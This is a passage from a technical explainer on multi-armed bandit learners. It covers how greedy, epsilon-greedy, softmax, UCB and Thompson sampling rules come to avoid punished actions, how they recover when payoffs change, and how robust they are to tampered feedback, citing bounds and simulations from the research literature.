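The other event is another version of the gambler's ruin. In the earlier examples, the probability of never quitting was the action's average divided by p, so it was proportional to the margin between that average and the safe payoff. Similarly, the probability that the worse product's average never falls below a threshold is at least proportional to the distance between the threshold and that product's true average. Here that distance is about 1/√N₀, which gives the bound. The two events depend on reviews of different products, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

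### Mild optimism, pessimism and Bayesian learning

Banihashem and colleagues extend the theorem to customers who may value a product at any figure within a confidence interval, which is a range around the average review that probably contains the true value. The interval runs from √(η/n) below the average to √(η/n) above it, where n is the number of reviews and η sets the width. With η at 2, the interval contains the true value at least 96 per cent of the time. An optimist uses the top of the interval and a pessimist the bottom, while others may favour recent reviews or pick a value at random.

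If the gap is small and N₀ is large enough compared with η, the probability of failure is still at least of order

√((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−constant × η)

Optimism can reduce the risk exponentially, much as each extra starting point did in the gambler's ruin. Banihashem and colleagues prove a matching upper bound on the regret of optimists, so this exponential rate is the best possible. But for any fixed η, the risk does not shrink as more customers arrive, and the expected loss grows in proportion to their number. To prevent this, η must grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does in standard exploration rules. Even a small share of optimistic customers, however, can greatly reduce the loss.

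Picking values at random from within the intervals doesn't remove the problem. Once the whole interval for the better product lies below the whole interval for the worse one, customers won't buy the better one, whichever values they pick.

A pessimistic learner is harder to sway with a few lucky results, but it penalises whichever action has less data, even if that action is better. Suppose η = 1 and the better action has an average of 0.5 from 25 tries. The pessimist deducts 0.2 and values it at 0.3. If the worse action has an average of 0.4 from 400 tries, the pessimist deducts only 0.05 and values it at 0.35. A greedy learner would go back to the better action, but the pessimist stays with the worse one.

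The theorem for pessimists gives the same minimum failure rate as for greedy learners, at any level of pessimism, provided there are enough initial reviews. It does not prove that pessimists fail more often, but simulations by Banihashem and colleagues suggest that they do. Over 1,000 runs with averages of 0.55 and 0.45, and again with 0.51 and 0.49, failures were least common for optimistic learners, more common for greedy ones and most common for pessimists.

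Bayesian learners can get stuck too, even though their estimates are right on average in the sense that Denrell proved. Suppose a learner's prior gives one action an expected payoff of 0.6 and the other 0.5, and it always takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The difference between the two expected payoffs starts at 0.1 and changes with the evidence, but its expected future value always equals its current value. The learner first tries the second action when the difference reaches 0 or less. Because the difference can never exceed 1, its average can remain 0.1 only if it stays above 0 in at least 10 per cent of cases, and in those cases the learner never tries the second action.

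This is sometimes correct, because the second action may really be worse. But if the prior gives every combination of averages at least some minimum density, the second action is better in a fixed share of those cases, so the expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A group can abandon the better of two actions even when each person explores for their own benefit. Someone using an AI system to write a CV, for example, may try several prompts and keep the best result, and others can learn from what happened. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models this by giving each person a short series of choices, which they plan as well as possible for themselves using everyone's earlier results. Each try slightly reduces that person's payoff. For any fixed length of series, the group abandons the better action with positive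 probability. An exception would be two actions with fixed payoffs, where each person makes two choices and values only the better result. The first person would then try both and show everyone else which is better.

### Greedy choice with very many actions

Greedy learning can work well when many actions are nearly as good as the best. If one gives poor results, the learner moves to another, so it explores without being designed to. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, call this free exploration and also connect it to the ruin of a random walk.

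Suppose that a tenth of the actions are close to the best, and that each of these has a one-in-three chance that its average never falls below some fairly high level. The probability that none of k actions meets both conditions is (29/30)^k, which is 71 per cent for 10 actions but only 3 per cent for 100. Once the learner reaches an action that meets both, it will not settle on one whose average stays below that level.

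Bayati and colleagues study problems where each action's average payoff is random and the chance that it falls within a small distance of the maximum is proportional to that distance. For payoffs of 1 or 0, they show that a greedy learner with k actions has regret over T rounds of at most the order of the larger of k and T/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, k and T/k are both 100, and regret of that order is about as good as any method can achieve. With more than 100 actions over the same number of rounds, the learner can do well by picking a random subset and ignoring the rest. In their simulations, greedy learning on a subset beat all the exploration methods they tested.

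Jedor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the averages are random. Their bound depends on how many actions are within a small distance of the best, and it is useful only if that number grows with the number of rounds. They also emphasise short runs. When the actions are points on a line, their guarantee for greedy choice is better than the one for a leading exploration method until about round 12,000.

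These learners still abandon good actions permanently, quite possibly including the best one. They succeed because they end up with an action almost as good, so each mistaken avoidance loses little reward. Having many actions does not help if only one is good. When the others are all slightly worse, the minimum failure probability that Banihashem and colleagues prove rises with their number, up to a cap, because any of them could have a lucky run.

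### Decoys

A learner can also recover if the results of the action it takes provide information about the one it avoids. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when this is enough. Their learner has a finite list of possible worlds, each with an average payoff for every action. In each round it picks the world that best fits its results so far and takes the best action in that world.

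Suppose the learner knows that the averages of actions A and B add up to 1, and the true values are 0.7 and 0.3. If it starts by taking B, it will learn from the results that B averages 0.3. It can then infer that A averages 0.7, so it switches to A. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the true average of any inferior action is enough for the learner to conclude that the action isn't the best one.

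Now suppose that the list contains these two worlds instead:

| World | Average of A | Average of B | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |
| Decoy | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |

B has the same average reward in both worlds, so the learner can never find out which world it is in by taking B. A decoy is a possible world in which an inferior action would be the best choice and has the same average reward as it really does. Suppose the learner starts with one result from each action, and results are normally distributed around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The result for A will then be below 0.5 with probability 42 per cent. In that case the learner picks the decoy world and takes B forever, because it never sees a result that counts against its choice.

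A safe action with a known payoff always creates this danger, because its payoff is the same whether or not the risky action is good. In the gambler's-ruin example, the learner that quits acts as if the risky action had a negative average payoff, and getting 0 from the safe action every time gives it no evidence to correct that.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically if there is no decoy, whatever data the learner starts with. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one result per action, it gets stuck with positive probability and its expected regret grows in proportion to time. Their general lower bound on that probability can be extremely small, however, so the theorem does not establish that getting stuck is common.

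Most familiar structures do have decoys. For example, a machine might have two switches, with a payoff equal to the sum of their effects. The first switch adds 0.6 when up and subtracts 0.6 when down, and the second does the same with 0.2. The best setting has both up and pays 0.8. If the learner believes that the first switch adds only 0.2 when up and that the second subtracts 0.2 when up, it will put the first up and the second down, expecting 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The true payoff is 0.6 − 0.2, which is also 0.4, so the learner has no reason to change its beliefs. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all problems with this kind of linear structure, and for almost all problems where the learner knows only that similar actions have similar payoffs. Generalising from one action to others is therefore often not enough to make a learner return to an action it has abandoned.

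### Varied contexts

A learner that never explores is less likely to abandon a good action permanently when the situation changes from round to round and the learner can see how. For example, a site might recommend one of several flats to each visitor, where a flat's value is a weighted sum of its size, price and distance from work. The learner doesn't know the weights, which are the same for every flat. Since the available flats keep changing, the ones it recommends will differ in all three respects, and it will learn all the weights from the results. It can then work out the value of flats it has never recommended.

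Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists in such linear problems if the features vary in every dimension, independently for each option. Even very small variation is enough, although it may make learning slow. A decoy can appear if one weight matters only for a single option whose features never change, because the learner has to choose that option to learn the weight. If payoffs are not linear and the learner knows only that similar cases have similar payoffs, almost every problem has a decoy even when the contexts vary.

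Researchers disagree about how often real problems are varied enough. Jedor and colleagues doubt that many practical problems are, but they also cite a large comparison of contextual bandit methods in which greedy choice came a very close second.

Greedy choice succeeds in problems that have no decoy, but mostly because of the problems themselves. Slivkins and colleagues show that in such problems, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for any method that stops taking an action once the evidence has established that action's average and shown it to be inferior.

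## Which exploration rules ensure that a punished action is tried again?

A learner that never explores ends up repeating one action. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* proves that, in the setting it studies, a greedy learner takes a single action forever after some finite round. Exploration is the standard remedy, but a learner that explores can still abandon a good action permanently if its exploration declines too fast. There is an exact limit on how fast it can decline before this happens.

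### The infinite-sum condition

In each round, the learner takes a given action with some probability, which may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. With probability one, the learner takes the action infinitely often if these probabilities sum to infinity over all the rounds of a run, and only finitely often if the sum is finite. This is the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma, which *Small steps no more* (2025) uses to work out which actions a bandit learner keeps taking.

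A probability that shrinks to zero can have either kind of sum. Suppose that from round 101 onwards, a learner takes a punished action with probability 1/t in round t. The chance that it still hasn't done so by the end of round N is

(100/101) × (101/102) × … × ((N − 1)/N) = 100/N

If the learner tries the action with probability 1/t in round t, the chance that it has not tried the action since round 100 is 10 per cent by round 1,000 and 1 per cent by round 10,000, and keeps falling towards zero. The same calculation works from any later starting point, so the learner always tries the action again. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the chance never falls below 100/101, so the learner has a 99 per cent chance of never taking the action again. The results differ because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

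The sum must add up one learner's probability of taking the action in each round, not the average probability across many learners. In the gambler's-ruin example, a third of the greedy learners keep taking the risky action forever and two-thirds eventually stop. The average probability of taking it is therefore at least one-third in every round, and these averages add up to infinity. But once a learner has stopped, its probability is zero in every later round, so its own sum is finite.

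### Epsilon-greedy

An epsilon-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one of its actions at random. With K actions, even the one with the lowest estimate has a probability of at least ε/K in every round. If ε stays at 0.1 and there are two actions, the learner retries a dropped action about once in 20 rounds, so it usually avoids the action but never for good. However, it also keeps retrying actions that really are worse. If the dropped action's average reward is 0.2 lower, the learner loses an average of 0.01 per round for as long as it runs.

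Designers can reduce this loss by shrinking ε over time. With two actions, the schedule strongly affects how many random tries a dropped action gets.

| ε in round t | Expected random tries in a million rounds | Sum over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | infinite |
| 1/t^(1/3) | about 7,500 | infinite |
| 1/t | about 7 | infinite |
| 1/t² | 0.8 | finite |

With an exploration rate of 1/t², the action gets fewer than one random try on average, however long the learner runs, so permanent avoidance is likely. With 1/t, the learner never stops trying the action, but seven tries in a million rounds provide very little evidence. Slivkins gives a schedule close to 1/t^(1/3), with an extra factor that grows slowly, for which total regret after t rounds grows no faster than t^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

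Results don't affect exploration in an epsilon-greedy learner. It is as likely to explore an action that has just lost it 300 points as one that has lost it 3. Slivkins considers this a big flaw, because the learner tries hopeless actions at random as often as ones that are nearly the best.

### Softmax

Softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action depend on its estimate. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the usual formula:

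probability of action i = e^(estimate of i / τ) / sum of the same expression over all actions

The number τ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the learner becomes greedy, and as it rises without limit, the learner approaches choosing uniformly at random.

In the opening example, the learner's running average for the risky action fell to −0.33, while the safe action had a payoff of 0. With a temperature of 0.1, the learner still takes the risky action with a probability of 3.4 per cent each round. While it avoids the action, neither the estimate nor the probability changes, so the sum of the probabilities over all rounds is infinite. This holds for any fixed temperature above zero if payoffs are bounded, because the estimates then can't fall low enough for the probability to approach zero.

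In practice, the guarantee can be worthless. If the learner has seen only one result, a −3 from the risky action, a temperature of 0.1 gives that action a probability of about one in ten trillion per round. At a temperature of 1, the probability is almost 5 per cent.

When the temperature falls over time, the severity of the punishment can determine whether avoidance is permanent. Suppose the temperature in round t is 1/ln t, and the estimate for the risky action is g below the safe action's payoff. The probability of taking the risky action in round t is then roughly 1/t^g. The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is infinite if g is 1 or less, and finite if g is greater than 1. With an estimate of −0.33, the sum is infinite and the learner is certain to try the risky action again. After a single payoff of −3 in round 1, the sum is finite and the learner has an 82 per cent chance of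 never taking the risky action again.

A slower fall in temperature would avoid this, but the learner would then waste many rounds on bad actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, prove that every temperature schedule that moves in only one direction makes the learner either spend too much time on inferior actions or fail to identify the best one. According to *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), this can happen with only two actions whose payoffs are between 0 and 1.

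A rough calculation shows that a temperature low enough to limit tries of a worse action can also make the learner abandon a good one. Suppose an action is worse than the alternative by 0.1. To try it only on the order of ln t times by step t, the learner must choose it with a probability of about 1/t, which requires a temperature of 0.1/ln t. At that temperature, a good action whose estimate happens to be 0.2 below the alternative's has a probability of about 1/t², so the learner may never try it again.

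Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the problem to softmax ignoring how uncertain each estimate is. An action that averages −3 after one result gets the same probability as an action that averages −3 after a thousand. One repair, from *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019), is to interrupt softmax with phases of pure exploration that grow longer over time. These phases make the sum infinite for every action, whatever its estimate, and regret grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

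### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total. In the original version of UCB1, a standard rule of this kind for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the learner has tried that action. Slivkins explains that an action can have a high total because its results have been good or because the learner has tried it rarely, and either is a reason to take it.

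While the learner is not choosing an action, the action's number of tries, n, stays the same and ln t, the logarithm of the round number, keeps growing, so the bonus rises without limit. Suppose the safe action gives a known reward of 0.5 and gets no bonus, and the risky action has an average of 0.2 after 200 tries. The risky action's bonus passes 0.3 at about round 8,100, and the learner then tries it again. If the average stays at 0.2, the learner tries the action once more each time the round number grows by another 4.6 per cent. It never stops trying the risky action, but does so in a shrinking share of rounds.

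*Complexity Analysis of a Countable-armed Bandit Problem* (2023) proves by contradiction that UCB1 keeps trying every action. Suppose that in some run the learner takes certain actions only finitely often. Their bonuses eventually grow in proportion to √(ln t). The other actions have averages of at most 1, and their bonuses grow more slowly because the learner keeps trying them. A neglected action must therefore eventually have the highest total, and the learner takes it. The same argument applies after every such try, which contradicts the assumption that the tries end. The Borel–Cantelli lemma doesn't help to prove this in general, because UCB1 chooses without randomness. Each action's probability is 0 or 1 in every round, so the sum of these probabilities merely counts the tries.

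This guarantee is stronger than the one for epsilon-greedy because it holds in every possible run, not just with probability one. *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (2021) relies on the same property of UCB1. The guarantee requires the logarithm in UCB1's bonus to keep growing. For the optimistic customers that Banihashem and colleagues studied, however, the bonus stops growing when the reviews stop.

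UCB1 also loses less reward to exploration than epsilon-greedy because it adapts to the results. Slivkins's guarantee for UCB1 with two actions is regret of order √t after t rounds, ignoring logarithms, compared with t^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy. At a million rounds, √t is 1,000 and t^(2/3) is 10,000.

### Thompson sampling

A learner that uses Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best. To do this, it keeps a probability distribution for each action's average payoff. In each round it draws a random value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw.

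Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and the safe action always gives 0.5. At the start, the learner regards every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After five failures in a row, it assigns a probability of 1/64 to a success rate above one half, so it takes the risky action once in 64 rounds on average. After ten failures, the probability is 1/2,048. While the learner neglects the risky action, its belief about that action doesn't change, whereas a UCB bonus would grow. The chance of taking the action therefore stays the same in every round, and because these chances sum to infinity, the learner always returns to it. If the risky action is worse, further results lower its chance again, and the avoidance is vanishing.

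The argument fails if the learner assigns zero probability to the action being better. It may do so from the start, for instance if it is certain that the success rate is at most 0.4. It may also rule out the risky action after a single punishment of −10, if it is certain that no good action ever yields −10. If that certainty is misplaced, the learner will wrongly avoid the action forever.

Cutting off unlikely values has a similar effect. Banihashem and colleagues consider a version of Thompson sampling that moves any draw outside a confidence interval to the interval's nearest edge. Suppose the safe action pays 0.5, and the interval for another action runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and doesn't widen over time. Ordinary Thompson sampling would occasionally draw a value above 0.5 for that action and try it, but the modified version never tries it because no draw can exceed 0.4.

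### Endless retrying and the bias against risk

If a learner tries every action infinitely often and keeps a running average of each action's rewards, its estimates approach the true averages. An epsilon-greedy learner with shrinking exploration therefore eventually prefers a strictly better action, however bad that action's first results were. But when two actions are equally good on average, it can still come to avoid the riskier one.

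Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, prove this for a safe action that always pays 0 and one or more gambles. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The exploration probability ε shrinks to zero, but its sum over all rounds is infinite.
- No gamble has a higher average than the safe action.
- Each gamble's payoffs follow a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its average.

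Under these conditions, the probability that epsilon-greedy takes the safe action approaches 1, even if a gamble also averages 0. An earlier version of the paper, *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022), adds that the result holds for a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner never stops trying the gamble, but the share of rounds in which it does so shrinks to zero. This avoidance is mistaken because the gamble is as good as the safe action, although avoiding it doesn't lower the learner's average payoff.

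With one gamble, the learner's total winnings from it follow a random walk, and the greedy choice depends only on whether that total is above or below zero. While the total is positive, the learner takes the gamble in nearly every round, so the total changes quickly and can soon fall below zero. After that, the learner takes the gamble only when it explores, so the total hardly changes and can stay negative for a very long time.

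With a fixed ε of 0.1, learners take the gamble in 95 per cent of rounds when their total is positive and in 5 per cent when it is negative. The typical distance that a fair random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after many rounds, positive totals are about √(0.95/0.05), or 4.4, times as far from zero as negative ones. Because the gamble is fair, the average total across all learners must still be zero, so there must be about 4.4 times as many learners below zero as above it. This puts 81 per cent of them below zero. With an ε of 0.01, the figure is 93 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as ε shrinks to zero.

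In their proof, Haupt and Narayanan show that the time since the total last crossed zero grows without limit. If the total is positive now, it must have stayed positive through almost that many steps. The chance that a fair random walk stays positive for n steps is about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6 per cent for 100 steps and 0.6 per cent for 10,000. A negative total need not have lasted through so many steps, because the learner takes so few while the total is negative.

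Some simulations went outside the theorem's conditions. They included no perfectly safe action, only three gambles with the same average but different spreads. Epsilon-greedy chose the least variable gamble most often and the most variable least often, but unlike in the theorem, it did not settle completely on one.

In the simulation most relevant to mistaken avoidance, the risky action was the best on average, with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2 and a mean of 0.1. The alternatives were a sure 0 and a third action that always paid −1, and ε was 1/t. Across 100 runs, the learner still chose the sure 0 more than half the time after 1,000 rounds. The schedule probably contributed a good deal to this result. With three actions and an ε of 1/t, the risky action gets only about two or three random tries in 1,000 rounds, whereas 1/t^(1/3) would give it about 50. The simulation shows that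 the bias can reduce payoffs for a long time when exploration is scarce, but not how much it would reduce them under a schedule with more exploration.

Haupt and Narayanan suggest that a lender using such an algorithm might turn down applicants from groups with more variable credit histories, even if those applicants were more likely to repay. They offer this as an illustration and don't test it on lending data. They also prove that a sufficiently large UCB-style bonus removes the preference for the safe action. Their proof builds on *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021), which shows that under UCB, two closely matched actions each keep a share of rounds that doesn't shrink to zero.

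With a constant step size, the share of time a learner spends on a risky action can shrink to zero even if it keeps retrying the action forever and the action is strictly better. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.1, each stay with the better action averages at most about 1,000 tries. To return, the learner needs at least one random try, which takes about 2/ε rounds to occur when there are two actions. As ε shrinks to zero, these waits grow without limit, but the average stay does not. Such a learner therefore needs an exploration rate that stays above some fixed level.

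The table shows how each rule treats an action whose estimate has fallen below a known safe payoff. It assumes running averages and bounded payoffs, except for Thompson sampling, which uses beliefs instead of averages.

| Rule | Condition | Avoidance of the punished action |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | Permanent |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε fixed above zero | Long at most |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε shrinks to zero, infinite sum | Vanishing if the action is worse, or is an equally good symmetric gamble; ends if it is better |
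| Epsilon-greedy | Finite sum, such as 1/t² | Permanent with positive probability |
| Softmax | Temperature fixed above zero | Long at most, but possibly trillions of rounds |
| Softmax | Temperature 1/ln t | Permanent with positive probability if the estimate is more than 1 below the safe payoff |
| Upper confidence bounds | Bonus grows with ln t | Vanishing if the action is worse; never permanent |
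| Upper confidence bounds | Bonus depends only on the number of tries | Permanent once estimate plus bonus is below the safe payoff |
| Thompson sampling | Belief always leaves a chance that the action is better | Vanishing if the action is worse; never permanent |
| Thompson sampling | Belief rules out that the action is better | Permanent |

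## How long does avoidance last after many punishments, or after the punishment has stopped?

An exploration rule may guarantee that the learner will eventually retry a punished action, but the wait can be extremely long after many punishments. Punishments can build up quickly when something other than the learner's own rule picks the actions, for instance during a training phase.

Suppose a trainer imposes the risky action in each of the first n rounds and it pays −1 every time, while the safe action pays a known 0. The learner then chooses for itself using UCB1, with a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) in round t. It retries the risky action once

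−1 + √(2 ln t / n) > 0, which means t > e^(n/2)

After 10 punishments, UCB1 takes the action again at about round 150. After 50, it does so at about round 7 × 10¹⁰, and each further punishment makes the wait about 65 per cent longer. UCB1 would not have chosen the action this many times so early by itself. If it chooses freely from the start and the action always gives a reward of −1, it takes the action only about 28 times in a million rounds.

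These figures depend heavily on the size of the bonus. The standard formula is for payoffs between 0 and 1. Rescaling it for payoffs between −1 and +1 doubles the bonus, and the learner then retries the action once t exceeds e^(n/8), which is about round 520 after 50 punishments. The wait still grows exponentially, but it takes four times as many punishments to produce the same wait as with the standard bonus.

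| Rule | Approximate wait after 10 punishments | After 50 punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 200 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| UCB1, original bonus | 140 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| UCB1, doubled bonus | none | 470 |
| Thompson sampling | 2,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The Thompson learner in the table treats −1 as a failure and +1 as a success, and its prior makes all success rates equally likely. The safe action's reward of 0 corresponds to a success rate of one half.

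The number of punishments makes no difference to epsilon-greedy or softmax here, but UCB1 and Thompson sampling count each one as further evidence against the action. This is reasonable if payoffs never change, though it delays the learner's return to the action if they do.

### When a punished action becomes good

Suppose that after 50 imposed punishments, the risky action gives a reward of +1 every time. An epsilon-greedy learner with two actions and ε fixed at 0.01 tries it about once every 200 rounds. If the learner uses a running average, it needs 50 rewards to bring its estimate of the action's value back to 0, which takes about 10,000 rounds. With a constant step size of 0.1, it needs seven rewards, or about 1,400 rounds.

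The difference grows with the number of past punishments. After 500 punishments, a learner using a running average needs 500 good results, which take about 100,000 rounds, while one using a constant step still needs only seven good results. A constant step therefore speeds up recovery if the learner explores, even though it makes a greedy learner certain to abandon a good action eventually.

With the original bonus, UCB1 does not try the risky action again until round 7 × 10¹⁰, but then a single good result is enough to keep it on that action. The result raises the average from −1 to −0.96 and lowers the bonus only from 1 to 0.99, so their sum stays above 0.

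More exploration shortens the recovery after imposed punishments. With ε at 0.1, a learner that uses a running average recovers in about 1,000 rounds. More exploration does not help in the same way if the learner's own exploration produced the punishments. Suppose the action is bad for 10,000 rounds before it becomes good. With ε at 0.01, the learner collects about 50 punishments and then needs about 10,000 rounds to offset them. With ε at 0.1, it collects about 500 but still needs about 10,000 rounds.

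Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove this in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 for about half the run and 1 afterwards. For every value of ε, an epsilon-greedy learner with running averages loses on average at least one-eighth of a unit of reward per round over the whole run. They call the cause belief inertia, meaning that results from before a change make the learner slow to revise its ranking of the actions.

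UCB1 can be slow to return to an action that has improved, even if that action's past rewards were no worse than the other action's. Suppose actions A and B both give a reward of 0 for the first 6,000 rounds, so UCB1 tries each 3,000 times. Then A starts giving 1 and B starts giving 0.09. The two are tied, so the learner has an even chance of trying B first. If it does, B's average rises slightly while A's stays at 0, and the learner keeps taking B. A's bonus grows with the logarithm of the round number, which guarantees that the learner eventually returns to A, but only at about round 850,000.

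This example follows a construction by Mendelson and Tadmor, who prove that with two actions and a run longer than about 400 rounds, a single change can make UCB lose an average of more than 0.15 per round. This is a worst-case bound, with the payoffs and the timing of the change chosen to mislead the learner, so it does not estimate the typical loss.

A learner can also avoid a good action because another action has an outdated good record. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated three actions with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 over 10,000 rounds. The third action's rate rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB1 switched to the third action quickly because it had rarely tried that action and the action's bonus was large. After round 5,000, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the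 first action.

### Forgetting old results

Unlike the constant-step rule, sliding-window and discounted UCB rules reduce the weight of old results as rounds pass, whether or not the learner takes the action. A sliding-window learner uses only the results from the last τ rounds. A discounted learner keeps all its results but multiplies their weights by γ, a number slightly below 1, every round.

Suppose a learner with a window of 1,000 rounds starts with the same 50 punishments, and its bonus is √(2 ln τ / n), where n counts only the tries in the window. After round 1,000, the punishments begin to drop out of the window. At about round 1,040, only 13 are left, the bonus exceeds 1, and the learner retries the action. With discounting at γ = 0.999, the average stays at −1, but the total weight of the punishments shrinks, and the learner retries the action after about 1,300 rounds.

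The drawback is that the learner keeps being punished if the action is still bad. With a window of 1,000 rounds, it retries the action whenever the window contains 13 or fewer tries, so it receives about 14 punishments per 1,000 rounds for as long as it runs. A longer window makes these punishments less frequent but delays recovery.

| Window | First retry after 50 punishments | Punishments per million rounds if the action stays bad |
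|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | round 1,040 | 14,000 |
| 10,000 rounds | round 10,030 | 1,900 |
| 100,000 rounds | round 100,030 | 240 |
| None (UCB1) | round 7 × 10¹⁰ | 28 in the first million |

The best window depends on how often payoffs change. Garivier and Moulines prove that a designer who knows the number of rounds T and the number of changes N can choose a window that keeps the number of inferior actions to the order of √(N T log T). For payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula gives a window of about 7,400 rounds if payoffs change once in a million rounds, and about 740 if they change 100 times. The limit for discounting is slightly weaker, on the order of √(N T) log T. Both limits loosen as the gap between the actions' average payoffs narrows.

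No rule can avoid the trade-off between repeated punishment and late discovery that an action has improved. Garivier and Moulines show that, under mild conditions, a rule with regret R on a problem with fixed payoffs has regret of at least order T/R on some version of that problem in which an inferior action temporarily becomes the best. UCB1's regret grows only like log T when payoffs are fixed, so its regret can be of order T/log T when they change. For any rule, at least one of the two regrets must be of order √T or more.

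Sliding windows fall short of what is possible over very long runs. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, for any choice of window, there is a problem with at most one change on which the sliding-window rule has regret of at least

(1/20) × (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

for K actions, unless this exceeds T/20. A short window makes the learner forget which of two similar actions is better, while a long one preserves misleading results after a change. A randomised rule called EXP3.S guarantees regret of order √(K T ln(K T)) on the same class of problems, which grows more slowly. There is no conflict with the guarantee from Garivier and Moulines, because theirs holds the gap between the actions fixed as the run gets longer.

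The theorem does not show that the window rule is worse in runs of ordinary length. With two actions and a million rounds, the theorem's minimum regret for the window rule is about 1,500, while the guarantee for EXP3.S is a regret of at most about 15,000. In Garivier and Moulines's simulations, both the window and discounting did better than EXP3.S. *Agent57* (2020) describes a larger system, which learns to play Atari games and uses a simplified sliding-window UCB rule combined with epsilon-greedy exploration.

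### Restarts and change detection

A learner can also erase all its results and start again. *DARLING* (2026) distinguishes restarts on a fixed schedule from restarts triggered by evidence of a change. Scheduled restarts discard useful results if they are frequent and leave the learner relying on outdated ones if they are rare. If UCB1 restarts every 10,000 rounds, it takes an action that always gives a reward of −1 about 19 times between restarts, or about 1,900 times in a million rounds. A 10,000-round window leads to the same number.

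A change detector can avoid many of these unnecessary restarts. One standard test splits an action's results at every possible point and checks whether the averages before and after differ by more than chance would explain. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold for this test in its experiments. With that threshold and a planned run of a million rounds, it takes four good results to trigger a restart after 50 punishments but only three after 500, because a change stands out more clearly against a longer consistent record. The running average, by contrast, moves less with each new result as the record grows.

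The detector still needs those three or four results. Good bandit rules rarely try actions that look worse, so they can miss changes in those actions. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore combine an ordinary bandit rule with a detector and a schedule of forced tries. When the detector finds a change in any action's results, the method resets the bandit rule and clears the records of every action. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) describes a similar procedure that forces a try of each action in turn.

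Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of bandit problem, the method's regret grows in proportion to √(N T), ignoring logarithms, even when N is not known in advance. The guarantee requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart to allow time for detection. They also report that a recently discovered error invalidates the published proof for MASTER, a prominent earlier method that does not require the frequency of payoff changes as an input.

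With two actions, no change in a run of 50,000 rounds can meet the spacing condition, because the theorem's formula forces each action only once every 74,000 rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested the method in simulated runs of 50,000 rounds without enforcing the condition, and report that it consistently beat its competitors. In problems with a limited list of actions, the version they tested also gave the detector the results of the learner's ordinary choices.

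These simulations are weaker evidence about cases where only the punished action improves. Most of the abrupt changes redrew payoffs across the whole problem, so the learner could notice them from the results of the action it was already taking. When only an avoided action changes, the learner has to try that action to find out, either because it is forced to or through its own exploration, unless the results of other actions carry information about it.

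Methods that restart learning when they detect a change depend on accurate detection. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that their regret guarantees typically assume that changes are detectable, and it studies what happens when a detector misses one. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) warns that simply attaching a detector to an existing learning rule can cause unreliable detection and too many resets. A full reset after a false alarm erases the evidence against actions that really are bad, so the learner has to be punished again to relearn to avoid them.

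### False punishments

A learner can also avoid a good action because someone has tampered with its feedback. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of a bot that repeatedly triggers an advert without clicking on it, which makes the advert look unpopular. They point out that if a learner permanently eliminates actions, false results in a number of early rounds proportional to log T can be enough to make it drop the best action for good. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, describe a method that keeps trying actions that look bad. Its regret is at most proportional to the total amount of tampering, plus terms that grow roughly with the square of log T.

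## Can learners that adjust action probabilities directly get stuck too?

The learners described so far keep an estimate or a belief about each action and choose by comparing them. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probability of each action directly, without keeping either. It makes an action more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. Developers use policy-gradient methods to train language models, and the simplest of these methods is softmax policy gradient on a bandit. Softmax policy gradient can avoid a good action for a very long time, and a faster variant can avoid one forever.

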